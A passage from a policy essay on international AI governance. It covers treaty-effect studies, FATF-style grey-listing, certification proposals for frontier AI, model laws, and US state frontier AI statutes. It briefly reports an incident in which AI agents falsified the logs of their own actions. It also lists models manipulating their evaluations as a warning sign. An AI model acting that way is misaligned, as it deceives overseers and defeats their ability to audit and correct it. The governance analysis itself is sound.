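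More surprisingly, studies that measured a treaty's effect from signature found the largest changes. According to Hoffman's *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, effects were much smaller after ratification and absent after entry into force. The review's explanation is that negotiation itself changes what governments regard as normal. If so, negotiating a model law might have some of the same benefit. But governments may also sign treaties when they are already changing their policies, in which case a study that starts at signature would credit the treaty with changes that would have happened anyway.

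The review deserves some trust because the team had published a protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, which planned comparisons by policy field, enforcement and number of parties. That makes it less likely that the researchers went looking for a striking result. Still, the method has limits:

- To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A small effect in a very large dataset can produce a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in a small one.
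- A result that is not statistically significant is not proof of no effect, especially in fields with few good studies.
- States do not join treaties at random. Nearly every country has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which leaves almost nobody to compare the parties with.
- States may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. Enforcement clauses would then look effective even if they changed little.

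Poirier and Hoffman call for better and broader evidence, yet they conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That is a strong recommendation to base on comparisons between such different treaties.

#### Binding and non-binding agreements on rivers

In a narrower study, *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, Köppel and Sprinz (2019) directly compared 15 binding and nine non-binding agreements on rivers that flow from one European country into another, where the upstream country has little reason to pay for cleaner water downstream. They measured organic pollution by how much oxygen microbes used in a water sample over five days, and compared changes in rivers with and without agreements from 1990 to 2007, allowing for factors such as river flow, population and income.

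Binding agreements improved water quality by 0.302 on the study's logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, pollution was about 26% lower than it would otherwise have been. The estimate for non-binding agreements was −0.002, effectively zero. Binding agreements with precise obligations and provisions for monitoring and settling disputes had about twice the effect of vaguer binding ones.

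That last result rests on one river system, because all the precise, closely supervised binding agreements in the data were in the Danube basin. When Köppel and Sprinz compared the Danube with unregulated rivers alone, the advantage disappeared. The estimated effect became strongly negative when they controlled for new sewage treatment plants, though missing data removed nearly half their observations. Controlling for the plants may also hide part of an agreement's effect, because building them is one of the main ways an agreement could clean up a river. The simpler finding, that binding agreements work better than non-binding ones, held up better. Even so, countries may sign binding agreements because they have already decided to clean up.

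Earlier researchers, by contrast, often found non-binding agreements more effective. Köppel and Sprinz cite Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, who argued in 1998 that soft law had changed behaviour more than treaties had. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young found in 2011 that binding rules raised compliance only slightly at best, and that non-binding agreements did better at solving the underlying problem. Köppel and Sprinz think the disagreement may arise because they measured the water itself, while others looked at what governments did.

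These findings don't settle how well model laws work, because model laws fit neither category well. The non-binding agreements in such studies are things like action plans and declarations, which a polluter can ignore without breaking any law, whereas an enacted model law is a statute. The Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* lists several reasons why legal form could affect behaviour. Some operate between states, which judge a broken treaty more harshly than a broken political promise. A model law lacks that advantage. Others operate inside a country, where binding rules shape officials' routines, strengthen domestic campaigners and give courts something to apply. A properly enacted model law should have those advantages, so the river study's discouraging result for soft law probably understates the effect of enacted model laws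 and is most relevant to those that nobody enacts.

### Routes in the places that host frontier developers

Transposing a frontier AI rule would follow different routes in the United States, the EU, Britain and China.

| | Joining a treaty | Enacting a model law | Faster instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | President, with two-thirds of the senators voting | Both houses of Congress and the president, or a state legislature | Agency rules under existing statutes |
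| **EU** | Council of member governments, usually with Parliament's consent | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Commission acts under the AI Act |
| **Britain** | Government, after Parliament has had 21 sitting days to object | Act of Parliament | Ministers' regulations under an existing act |
| **China** | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, for important treaties | The Congress or its Standing Committee | State Council regulations and ministry rules |

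#### The United States

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can defeat it. A bill needs a simple majority to pass, but under the Senate's filibuster rule it usually takes 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block it. A treaty therefore usually needs seven more Senate votes than a bill, but a bill must also pass the House of Representatives. A treaty also has the advantage that it can stay before the Senate for years, while an unfinished bill lapses when each two-year Congress ends. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

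The Senate often declares, as a condition of consent, that a treaty is not self-executing. If it did so for a treaty requiring tests of frontier models, both houses would still have to pass a statute before a court could enforce the treaty against a developer.

State legislatures can move sooner. California's governor signed a law on frontier developers in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But Congress can override state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a national AI framework and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues (2026) explain that the order does not itself pre-empt those laws, although they see it as a marked escalation. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but pre-empting a state statute takes federal law, normally an act of Congress.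 If Congress passed such an act, a model law could lose its force even in states that had enacted it faithfully.

#### The European Union

The EU would most likely adopt a model law's provisions by amending the AI Act. Because the act is a regulation, the same text would apply in all 27 member states. A directive would be slower and less uniform, because each national parliament would have to transpose it into national law. National parliaments have little scope to act alone on general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises under the act.

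The Commission can also change the computing threshold at which the act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, without a full new law, though Parliament and the member governments can object. This procedure would suit a model law that kept its thresholds in an annex.

To apply the Council of Europe convention to companies, the EU is relying largely on the AI Act, a law passed for other reasons. That can be a good way to comply, but a count of ratifications would include a new commitment even though developers may notice no new duty. This is a reason to check what a party did to transpose a treaty, as well as whether it ratified.

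#### Britain

In Britain, the difficulty is usually the law's reach rather than its passage through Parliament, because only a few frontier developers, notably Google DeepMind, are based there.

In December 2024, while UK ministers were preparing a bill on frontier AI, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, by Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, reported on a meeting of experts. They recommended that the bill rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, with a reserve power to act directly in emergencies. Under their proposal, the bill would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom.

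A shared model law would make that approach much easier to operate. A British regulator that accepts an American or French safety assessment has to know whether the foreign law required the same tests and whether anyone enforced it. If the regulator relied on the ten-provision count, it would make the dangerous mistake of trusting Country A's assurances over Country B's.

#### China

China can regulate quickly when it doesn't need a statute. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI services in April 2023, and a revised version took effect that August. Those rules cover services offered to the public, so limits on training would need a new legal text. A statute takes longer because it normally goes through three readings in the Standing Committee, but it binds ministries as well as companies.

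China's constitution has no general rule on whether treaties apply directly in court, and practice varies by subject. In 1987 the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to apply the New York Convention, and they do. A treaty on frontier AI would probably depend on new regulations, because it would mostly specify what officials must demand of developers.

Foreign governments could read a Chinese law and compare it with the model law within days. Learning how officials apply it would be much harder, because a regulator can settle matters privately with a company and need not publish its reasons. American export and security decisions can be nearly as opaque. A conformity score based on published law would therefore be easiest to produce for the two countries whose conduct matters most, but least able to reassure either country about the other.

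## Getting states to comply with a standard that does not bind them

A low conformity score does not hurt a government unless somebody reacts to it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, relies on banks to react. Its standards are not legally binding, yet about 200 countries and territories have committed to them, and if a government falls short, foreign banks may avoid companies from that country. Some researchers and former officials want to copy this arrangement for frontier AI. FATF's record partly supports their case, but its pressure has worked best on countries that depend on the world's banks far more than the banks depend on them.

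### How FATF turns a bad review into a cost

The G7 group of rich democracies founded FATF because it feared that drug money was endangering the banking system, according to *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). It needed only a short paragraph in its 1989 summit declaration, not a treaty, as Trager (2026) recalls in a Foreign Affairs article proposing a similar body for AI. FATF began with 16 members and now has 40. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have agreed to apply the same rules.

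FATF issued 40 recommendations in 1990 and has revised them several times. They set out what national law must achieve. For example, banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious payments. FATF leaves the statutory wording to each country, but the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the International Monetary Fund have published model provisions that a parliament can enact to meet the standard. Unlike UNCITRAL's model laws, these provisions are backed by a separate international standard.

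A team of experts reviews each country roughly every ten years. The team grades national law against every FATF recommendation, on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. It also visits the country to judge whether the system works, for instance whether prosecutors bring cases and courts confiscate criminals' money. FATF's members discuss the team's report before publishing it.

A country with enough failing grades automatically becomes eligible for listing, but it gets some time to improve first. If it does too little, FATF puts it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and publishes what the country still has to fix. The "blacklist" is for the most serious cases, and FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

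Grey-listing can delay payments to a country without prohibiting them. Suppose a furniture maker in a grey-listed country is expecting $50,000 from a customer in Germany. The German bank's software rates the payment as riskier because of the country, so staff ask for more documents and the money arrives two weeks late. If the furniture maker's bank sends little business to Germany, the German bank may decide that the checks cost more than the account earns and close the account, which that bank uses to receive euros. The furniture maker and its bank then both have a reason to lobby their government for better laws.

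Banks take these checks seriously because their own regulators punish failures. Standard Chartered, a British bank, paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches, according to a talk by the political scientist Julia Morse at the UCLA Burkle Center. FATF therefore depends on binding national law, which applies mostly to banks.

### The treaty on terrorist financing

In December 1999 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention that requires its parties to make terrorist financing a crime. By 11 September 2001 only Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan had ratified it. Seventeen days after the attacks, the Security Council ordered every state to criminalise terrorist financing and urged them to join the convention. The convention had the 22 ratifications it needed by March 2002 and entered into force a month later. Its text had not changed, so ratification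 was probably slow at first more because of governments' priorities than because of the burden of ratifying.

National laws took longer. Morse's talk gives rough counts of the countries with a strong law against terrorist financing, which can be compared with the number of parties to the convention.

| | Parties to the convention | Countries with a strong law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 4 | fewer than 10 |
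| 2009 | more than 160 | about 20 |
| 2015 | more than 180 | more than 100 |

By 2009 most states had promised in a convention to criminalise terrorist financing, and the Security Council had made it compulsory for all of them, but few had a strong law. This gap is partly a matter of definition. FATF expects states to punish anyone who funds a terrorist, even if the money has no link to a particular attack, and a law could satisfy much of the convention without going that far. FATF began its present listing process in February 2010.

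FATF was not solely responsible for the laws passed after 2009. Its definition of the crime builds on the convention's, and it recommends that countries join the convention. FATF added regular checks and a consequence for countries that fail them.

### Did listing make countries pass laws?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that listing made weak laws more damaging to a country because international banks moved money out of listed countries. Morse tested whether listing sped up legislation by comparing how soon listed and unlisted countries passed a strong law. In the UCLA Burkle Center talk on a later book about the same subject, Morse reports that almost all listed countries had a strong law after 60 months, against about 25% of unlisted countries. The listed countries had started behind, since none of them had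 a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed.

Morse also says that listed countries were eight times more likely to pass a strong law. This figure presumably describes the rate at which countries passed laws in any given month, because the share of listed countries that passed one (100%) was only four times the share of unlisted countries that did (25%). If 75% of unlisted countries still had no strong law after 60 months, a rate eight times as high would leave 0.75⁸, or about 10%, of listed countries without one, which is close to what happened.

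FATF, however, listed the countries with the worst grades and told each one what to fix before it could leave the list. These instructions, and the outside help that often came with them, may explain some of the speed. Other countries probably passed laws to avoid a listing, which would make the comparison understate FATF's influence. The countries most dependent on cross-border banking complied fastest, which supports Morse's explanation. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending barely changed after the grey-listing but fell steeply once FATF threatened harsher measures, and companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad pressed for a new law.

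It is less certain that listing usually costs a country money. Morse's 2019 analysis linked listing to a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank lending. Other researchers later repeated the analysis and found that missing data had cut the sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When they included all 47, along with 88 that FATF never listed, the estimated fall was under 3% and no longer statistically significant. They then used a method better suited to countries listed at different times and found no clear effect on bank lending, investment or World Bank aid. Banking specialists told them that FATF's list has little influence because banks consult dozens of lists and detailed files on individual clients.

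But those newer estimates are imprecise. For bank lending, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, so Morse's 14% is well within it. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in the Inter-American Development Bank paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, looked more closely at the timing and found that money flowing into a country fell by between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP around a grey-listing. For an economy that produces $100 billion a year, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. They also report earlier work on payment messages between banks, which found that grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments.

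I don't think it is settled whether listing hurts a country, but governments passed the laws because they expected it to. A finance ministry in a small country has no safe way to test that expectation. The United States and China are much better placed to judge a threat against them.

### Bank capital standards, which have no blacklist

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, reviews whether its members comply with its standards but keeps no list of those that don't. Its 1988 accord requires internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $1 billion of ordinary corporate loans needs $80 million of shareholders' money and similar funds to absorb losses. The accord is not binding, so members have to write it into their national rules for it to take effect.

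Since 2012 the Basel Committee has checked whether its members' rules follow its standards. Reviewers compare a member's rules with the Basel text and publish a grade on a four-point scale. In December 2014 they graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because it had exempted banks' derivatives trades with many ordinary companies from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption. The reviews make departures from the standard easy to see, but a large member can accept a bad grade and leave its rules unchanged.

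Market access did matter when the committee first agreed on the standard. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint proposal on bank capital. Banks from Japan and continental Europe wanted to do business in New York and London, so their governments had good reason to negotiate a common rule before the United States and Britain imposed their own. This precedent is encouraging if the United States and China ever agree on a rule for AI and want others to follow, but much less so for a group of other countries trying to bring in those two.

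Members of the Basel Committee also wait for one another. The committee finished its latest package in 2017, with a planned start date of 2022. Britain and the EU have since postponed parts of it, largely because they did not want their banks to face tougher rules than American banks while the United States was still deciding on its own rules.

### Criticisms of FATF, and the replies

A government can pass a law to get off FATF's grey list and then hardly use it. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. FATF has responded by grading results as well as laws, and its current round of reviews, which began in late 2025, gives results more weight. But nobody can measure the most important result, the reduction in money laundering. GCSP estimates that criminals launder between $1.6 trillion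 and $4 trillion a year, a range so wide that it would hide even a large improvement. Terrorist attacks are easier to count. Morse finds fewer and less deadly attacks after countries pass strong laws, but warns that a government may pass such a law when it is already taking other steps against terrorism.

Banks also cut off people who have done nothing wrong. According to Morse, Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have one, and for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. The causes include FATF's lists, the general cost of compliance and newer Basel rules. An earlier paper, *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (Morse 2020), linked the bank rules that large economies imposed after the 2008 crisis to lower exports, because banks in weaker economies had less trade finance to offer. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the losses from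 grey-listing occur mainly in emerging and developing economies, and that removal from the list reverses only 40–70% of the losses.

FATF has responded by telling banks to judge each client's risk instead of abandoning whole countries. In 2024 it also changed its criteria to focus the reviews that lead to a listing on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and to give the poorest countries more time. These are sensible changes, but FATF can't order a bank to reopen an account. Anyone who relies on companies to impose a penalty has little control over how large it gets or how long it lasts.

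Another complaint is that a club of 40 members writes rules for some 200 countries and territories. Morse gives the example of Fiji, which might reasonably ask why it needs an elaborate system against a crime it rarely sees. The usual defence is that a small group can agree on stricter rules, and that criminals will move their money to any country left out. That defence applies quite well to AI, since a developer could also move to a country without rules. But the defence only justifies applying the rules to every country, not excluding most countries from writing them.

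FATF has been gentler with powerful members. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who owns a company, but FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law to fix the problem, FATF raised the grade in 2024, and a year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. Morse notes that Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were much slower to pass comprehensive laws on terrorist financing than some countries it did list. FATF has still grey-listed some members, such as Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but neither issues a currency that the rest of the world relies on, as the United States does.

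### Three proposals for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to deal with companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. The proposal does not cover AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

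The 2023 plan requires a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. If Brazil kept buying AI products from an uncertified country, for example, it would lose its own certificate, and the other members would have to restrict trade with it. Sanctions usually weaken because each country wants the others to bear the cost. Under this rule, countries would have to act together to stop enforcing the restrictions.

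Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, makes a broader case for the FATF model. Wagman chaired FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, so the article is well informed about the system but may be biased in its favour. Wagman thinks nuclear arms control is the wrong comparison, because states ran nuclear programmes at identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. Under this proposal, expert panels from the public and private sectors would assess both states and companies. Those that complied would gain market access, and the others would face rising costs. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but wants a wider coalition, such as the G20, to back it.

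Trager's article of 3 December 2026 revives the 2023 plan in a form that governments could set up quickly. A summit declaration would create a certifying body, just as one created FATF. The body would certify countries that meet its standards, list those that do not, and ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries. *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article, adds that compliant countries would get access to advanced models, computing power and trade agreements.

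Trager believes the body could be running within months, which is perhaps true of a secretariat and a first set of standards. But FATF didn't publish its first list until 2000, and didn't begin the process that Morse says led to the new laws until 2010. Trager also attributes FATF's success to banks pulling out of listed countries, the part of the record researchers dispute most.

### Standards and certificates

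Trager suggests that the standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside safety evaluations. States would have to ensure that AI develops its successors only under strict supervision and that people can stop the process. A common standard would fill a gap, because nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set a threshold at which a model needs extra caution but share no benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

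Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, prefers criteria that describe results, because technical rules go out of date within months. Wagman suggests that governments could agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. Specified work would slow or stop when the signs appeared.

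It is difficult to grade a country against such criteria. One reviewer may accept a weekly report to the regulator as "strict supervision", while another insists on a government engineer in the building. FATF's reviewers work from a handbook of nearly 200 pages and still disagree about what makes a system effective. An AI body would need a similar handbook before its certificates meant much, and I suspect it would take longer to negotiate than the standards.

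Certification would also be awkward for the United States from the start. The accord that President Trump and the AI companies signed in September is voluntary, so a reviewer checking for legal duties could not count it. The members would have to either refuse a certificate to the country with the most advanced developers or set a standard low enough for it to pass.

Under Trager's plan, the United States and China would have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, though the rules would still apply to them. If the group also decided listings by consensus, either country could block its own listing. A better rule would exclude the country under review from the decision. The group could also follow the World Trade Organization, which adopts a panel's ruling unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. Either change would make the certificates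 more credible, but would also make the United States and China less likely to join.

### Who would impose costs on the United States or China?

A hospital in Lyon that depends on an American model would lose a good deal by giving it up, whereas a bank in New York loses very little by dropping a client in Nauru. According to The Korea Times, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. If neither leading power had a certificate, members that applied the 2023 trade rules in full would cut themselves off from countries with about 90% of that capacity. Most would leave the organisation instead. The rule requiring members to enforce the restrictions holds them together only while they value trade with one another more than trade with non-members.

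Trager answers that other countries control parts of the supply chain that neither power can easily replace. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, Germany the optical equipment, and South Korea the memory. Japan and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking materials.

Governments have already used some of these restrictions against China, usually under American pressure. Using them against the United States would be harder. Most of the Dutch machines go to chip factories in Asia, so the measure that would seriously hurt American developers is a Taiwanese refusal to sell them finished chips. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and the Dutch machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say in where they go. These countries are physically able to hurt American developers, but I find it hard to imagine them doing so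 over the lack of an American safety statute.

Threatening to deny companies access to their markets is more believable. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members admit only AI companies that test models before release and accept independent audits. Suppose an American developer earns $100 billion a year, $30 billion of it in those countries. It would agree to testing if the tests and resulting delays cost $8 billion a year, but it would rather lose those countries' business than give up a training run it expected to be worth $50 billion.

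So states could probably use market access to secure testing, audits and incident reports, but not to limit training that a company or its government thinks will decide the race. In the earlier payoff example, a penalty of 1.5 was enough because cheating gained a state only 1. Market access also applies mainly to what a company sells. A developer could submit its commercial models for testing and keep a more capable one for its own research.

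The 2023 design certifies countries rather than companies. If the American government refused to take part but American developers agreed to the tests, members would want to keep buying from those developers and would end up certifying companies. That may be more practical, and it resembles how the EU already regulates foreign developers, but it would remove the pressure on the American government to pass a law.

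China's developers depend more on others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind the American leaders, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. This gives the United States considerable influence, which it has not used consistently. Fortune (2026) reported that in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the sales. Countries that joined a common export ban would worry that Washington might sell exemptions again.

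Import bans on Chinese AI would also let some of it through. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, expects developing countries to ignore American lectures if Chinese companies offer cheaper models and nobody else offers an alternative. Many Chinese models are free to download, so customs officers have nothing to stop at the border. Nor could they tell whether a programmer used such a model to write the software in an imported car. A rule that applied to every product with uncertified AI in its supply chain might soon cover most manufactured goods. It could also lead to disputes at the World Trade Organization, although members may restrict trade to protect life or national security.

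The strongest pressure on each leading power would therefore have to come from the other. *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI* (Lagardien, 2026) recounts that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. By November, according to the Bulgarian summary, Trump was saying that he and Xi Jinping agreed on introducing joint guardrails. Trager would still prefer an arrangement with many countries to a bilateral deal, because those countries' markets and suppliers would give both powers a reason to join, and membership would help the two powers sell their technology abroad. If both joined, they could have the kind of influence over other countries that New York and London had over foreign banks in 1987.

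Trager thinks the body is worth starting without them. It would reduce the risk from developers elsewhere, and it would give American and Chinese companies a reason to follow its rules to keep selling in places such as Europe, India and the Gulf. That seems right for testing and reporting. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article discussed earlier draws a similar line, arguing that middle powers can convene talks and draft standards but cannot enforce a pause.

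### What a statute shows about a laboratory

A reviewer can find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading American statutes and executive orders. As Trager points out, nobody needs to send inspectors to California. This makes the first stage of review cheap, and governments don't have to fear that foreign inspectors will steal secrets. This method works equally well for a treaty or a model law.

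Reviewers cannot tell from a statute whether companies are reporting their incidents. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had the same problem with banks, so it also grades results. Its reviewers can look at prosecutions, confiscated assets and the reports that banks file. A regulator for frontier AI might supervise only a handful of companies and bring no prosecutions for years. That could mean either that the companies complied or that the regulator did not check.

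Even an honest company may have misleading records. In the OpenAI incident that opens Trager's article, the agents found a way to falsify the logs of their actions. A national regulator that relied on those logs would have passed the error on to the international body, and the country might have kept its certificate.

Trager's plan would partly address this by requiring companies that rent out computing power to watch for activity that breaks the rules and report it, as banks report suspicious payments. Since every member would impose the same duty, a provider would not lose customers to a less watchful rival in another member country. Over time, the members could build a global register of computing power. In 2023, Trager and colleagues had already suggested exploring a register of AI chips, each with its own identifier.

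These reports would be most useful where the provider and the developer are separate companies. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would have to report on itself, whereas a bank reports on its customers. A provider can also see that a customer is using 100,000 chips for three months more easily than it can see why. The customer could be using the same chips to train a new model, run experiments on an old one or answer the public's questions. A regulator could use a surge in use to decide which developers to question, but it would still depend on them to answer truthfully.

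Finding research that a developer wants to hide would require in-person inspections, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes resident auditors to do them. According to the Bulgarian summary, Trager accepts that a body modelled on FATF could not match the checks used in nuclear arms control, or stop a secret state programme unless governments also tracked chips and allowed on-site inspections.

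## Model laws and model bills on AI so far

A certifying body like the one Trager proposes could approve a country only if that country had a suitable law on frontier AI, so many ministries would have to write one. They could draw on model texts from UNCITRAL and the Commonwealth, which cover AI systems only in trade, and on bills drafted by scholars and campaign groups, which go further. But the frontier rules that other legislatures have copied come from a California statute that was not issued as a model law.

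### Contracts that AI systems make

UNCITRAL's 2024 model law on automated contracting also applies to contracts that AI agents make. For example, a hotel's AI purchasing agent might order 20,000 towels instead of 200 from a supplier's AI sales agent, with nobody noticing until delivery.

The lack of human review does not by itself invalidate the contract. Article 7 attributes the order to the hotel, as the user of the system, unless the two companies have agreed on another procedure. The hotel cannot disown the order solely because it was unexpected. But under Article 8, which UNCITRAL marks as optional, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hotel did not expect it. A supplier that had sold the hotel 200 towels a month for years would have trouble denying that it should have known. In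 a country that leaves out Article 8, the hotel would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

The model law puts no duties on the companies that build AI. Article 2 does not affect existing or future rules on the design, commissioning, operation or use of automated systems. Article 10 is probably the most useful provision for someone drafting a text on frontier AI. Under it, a company normally cannot escape the consequences of breaking a law just because it used an automated system.

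UNCITRAL's table of adoptions for September 2026 has no column for the model law, so there is no official count of the states that have enacted it. States that have laws based on the 1996 text on electronic commerce could add it to them fairly easily, but early adopters of that text may not adopt later ones. Canada, for example, has adopted none of UNCITRAL's later model laws on electronic commerce, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

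Governments also have a reason to wait before enacting the 2024 text on automated contracting, because they might have to revise their laws within a few years. In May, UNCITRAL (2026) published an outline that merges six of its electronic commerce texts, including that one, and described states' uptake of the six as uneven. eTrade for all reports that the commission agreed at its 2026 session to further work on both the merger and automated contracting.

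In September 2025, the Commonwealth adopted a model law that includes UNCITRAL's main provisions on automated contracting. Sections 14 to 16 of the Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025) repeat them almost word for word. The model law also covers electronic signatures and documents, and it replaces the Commonwealth's 2002 text on electronic transactions.

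Section 15 of the Commonwealth text miscopies UNCITRAL's Article 8. The article ends with a separate paragraph that preserves other legal rules on the consequences of an automated action. The Commonwealth text prints this paragraph as a third item in the list of conditions, followed by a closing bracket with no opening one. A parliament that enacted section 15 as printed would give its courts a list of three conditions when only the first two are conditions. The section also omits any sign that UNCITRAL treated the rule as optional. Anyone checking a Commonwealth country's conformity would first have to decide which of the two model laws to compare it with.

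### Drafts by scholars and campaign groups

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a Chinese draft published in June 2025 by Zhou, Cao and 28 co-authors, has the widest scope. It proposes a general AI statute that would place duties on both developers and providers. Companies would need a licence only for activities on a "negative list". The draft would also give providers of generative AI some protection from liability, protect whistleblowers and offer tax incentives to small companies.

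The published summary of MAIL 3.0 mentions neither a computing threshold nor limits on training. The draft's effect on frontier development would therefore depend largely on what officials put on the negative list. It could still be useful in negotiations because it shows which legal concepts Chinese lawyers already work with.

The Center for AI Policy (2025), a non-profit in Washington, wrote a much stricter bill for the US Congress, the Responsible AI Act. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, and those that make only narrow systems. Any other developer would have to hire an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards were adequate to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before it issued a permit to deploy the model. The bill also sets security standards for AI data centres and gives the government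 emergency powers.

This bill comes closer than MAIL 3.0 to what the leaders' call of September 2026 asked for. However, the permit is for deployment, so a developer could finish training a dangerous model before the new office had to approve anything. Tam, who writes for the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits or evaluations before deployment, but none has become law.

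The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a 2026 model bill for US states, relies on courts instead of a new agency. It classes a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, so people harmed by the model can sue under existing law on defective products. If the developer, a distributor and the business using the model all helped cause the harm, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The developer cannot use a contract to shift its liability to its customers.

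The bill would influence development by having judges later consider how well the developer had tested and secured the model, and whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time. Developers would have to keep records for six years after release, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. Obeying safety regulations would not be a complete defence.

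The threat of a lawsuit deters developers least from the largest disasters. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more from a $5 trillion catastrophe than from a $500 billion one, so liability gives it little extra reason to prevent the larger one. A liability law would work better alongside a duty to test than in place of one.

The bill also has a drafting problem. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than "[10^26]" floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform. It separately covers anyone who develops a "frontier AI model", which it defines as one that works in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death, serious injury or severe psychological harm without meaningful human control. Many ordinary chatbots might fit that definition, so if a state raised the number in brackets to spare smaller companies, the bill could still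 cover them.

### How American states copied one another

New York and Illinois now have laws that closely resemble SB 53, the frontier AI law that California's governor signed in September 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares these laws with pending and failed bills, the EU's rules and industry commitments up to June 2026.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, used the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It would have placed duties on data centre operators and auditors as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down. After the governor vetoed it in September 2024, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, wrote the less demanding SB 53.

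New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, but New York's governor did not sign it until December. The final text dropped the duty to hire outside auditors, the protection for whistleblowers and the ban on deploying models that posed too great a risk, and it adopted California's threshold.

| | SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
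|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Vetoed in 2024 | Signed in September 2025 | Signed in December 2025 | Approved in 2026 |
| **Start** | None | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from 2028 |
| **Harm that counts as catastrophic** | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Outside audit** | Required | Developer discloses whether it used one | Developer discloses whether it used one | Required every year |
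| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| **Deadline if lives are in imminent danger** | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Ability to shut a model down** | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

All three laws that passed mainly require a developer to write and publish a safety framework (with sensitive parts removed), assess its models for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks it finds. Illinois restored the outside audit requirement that California and New York had dropped, and also put duties on the auditors.

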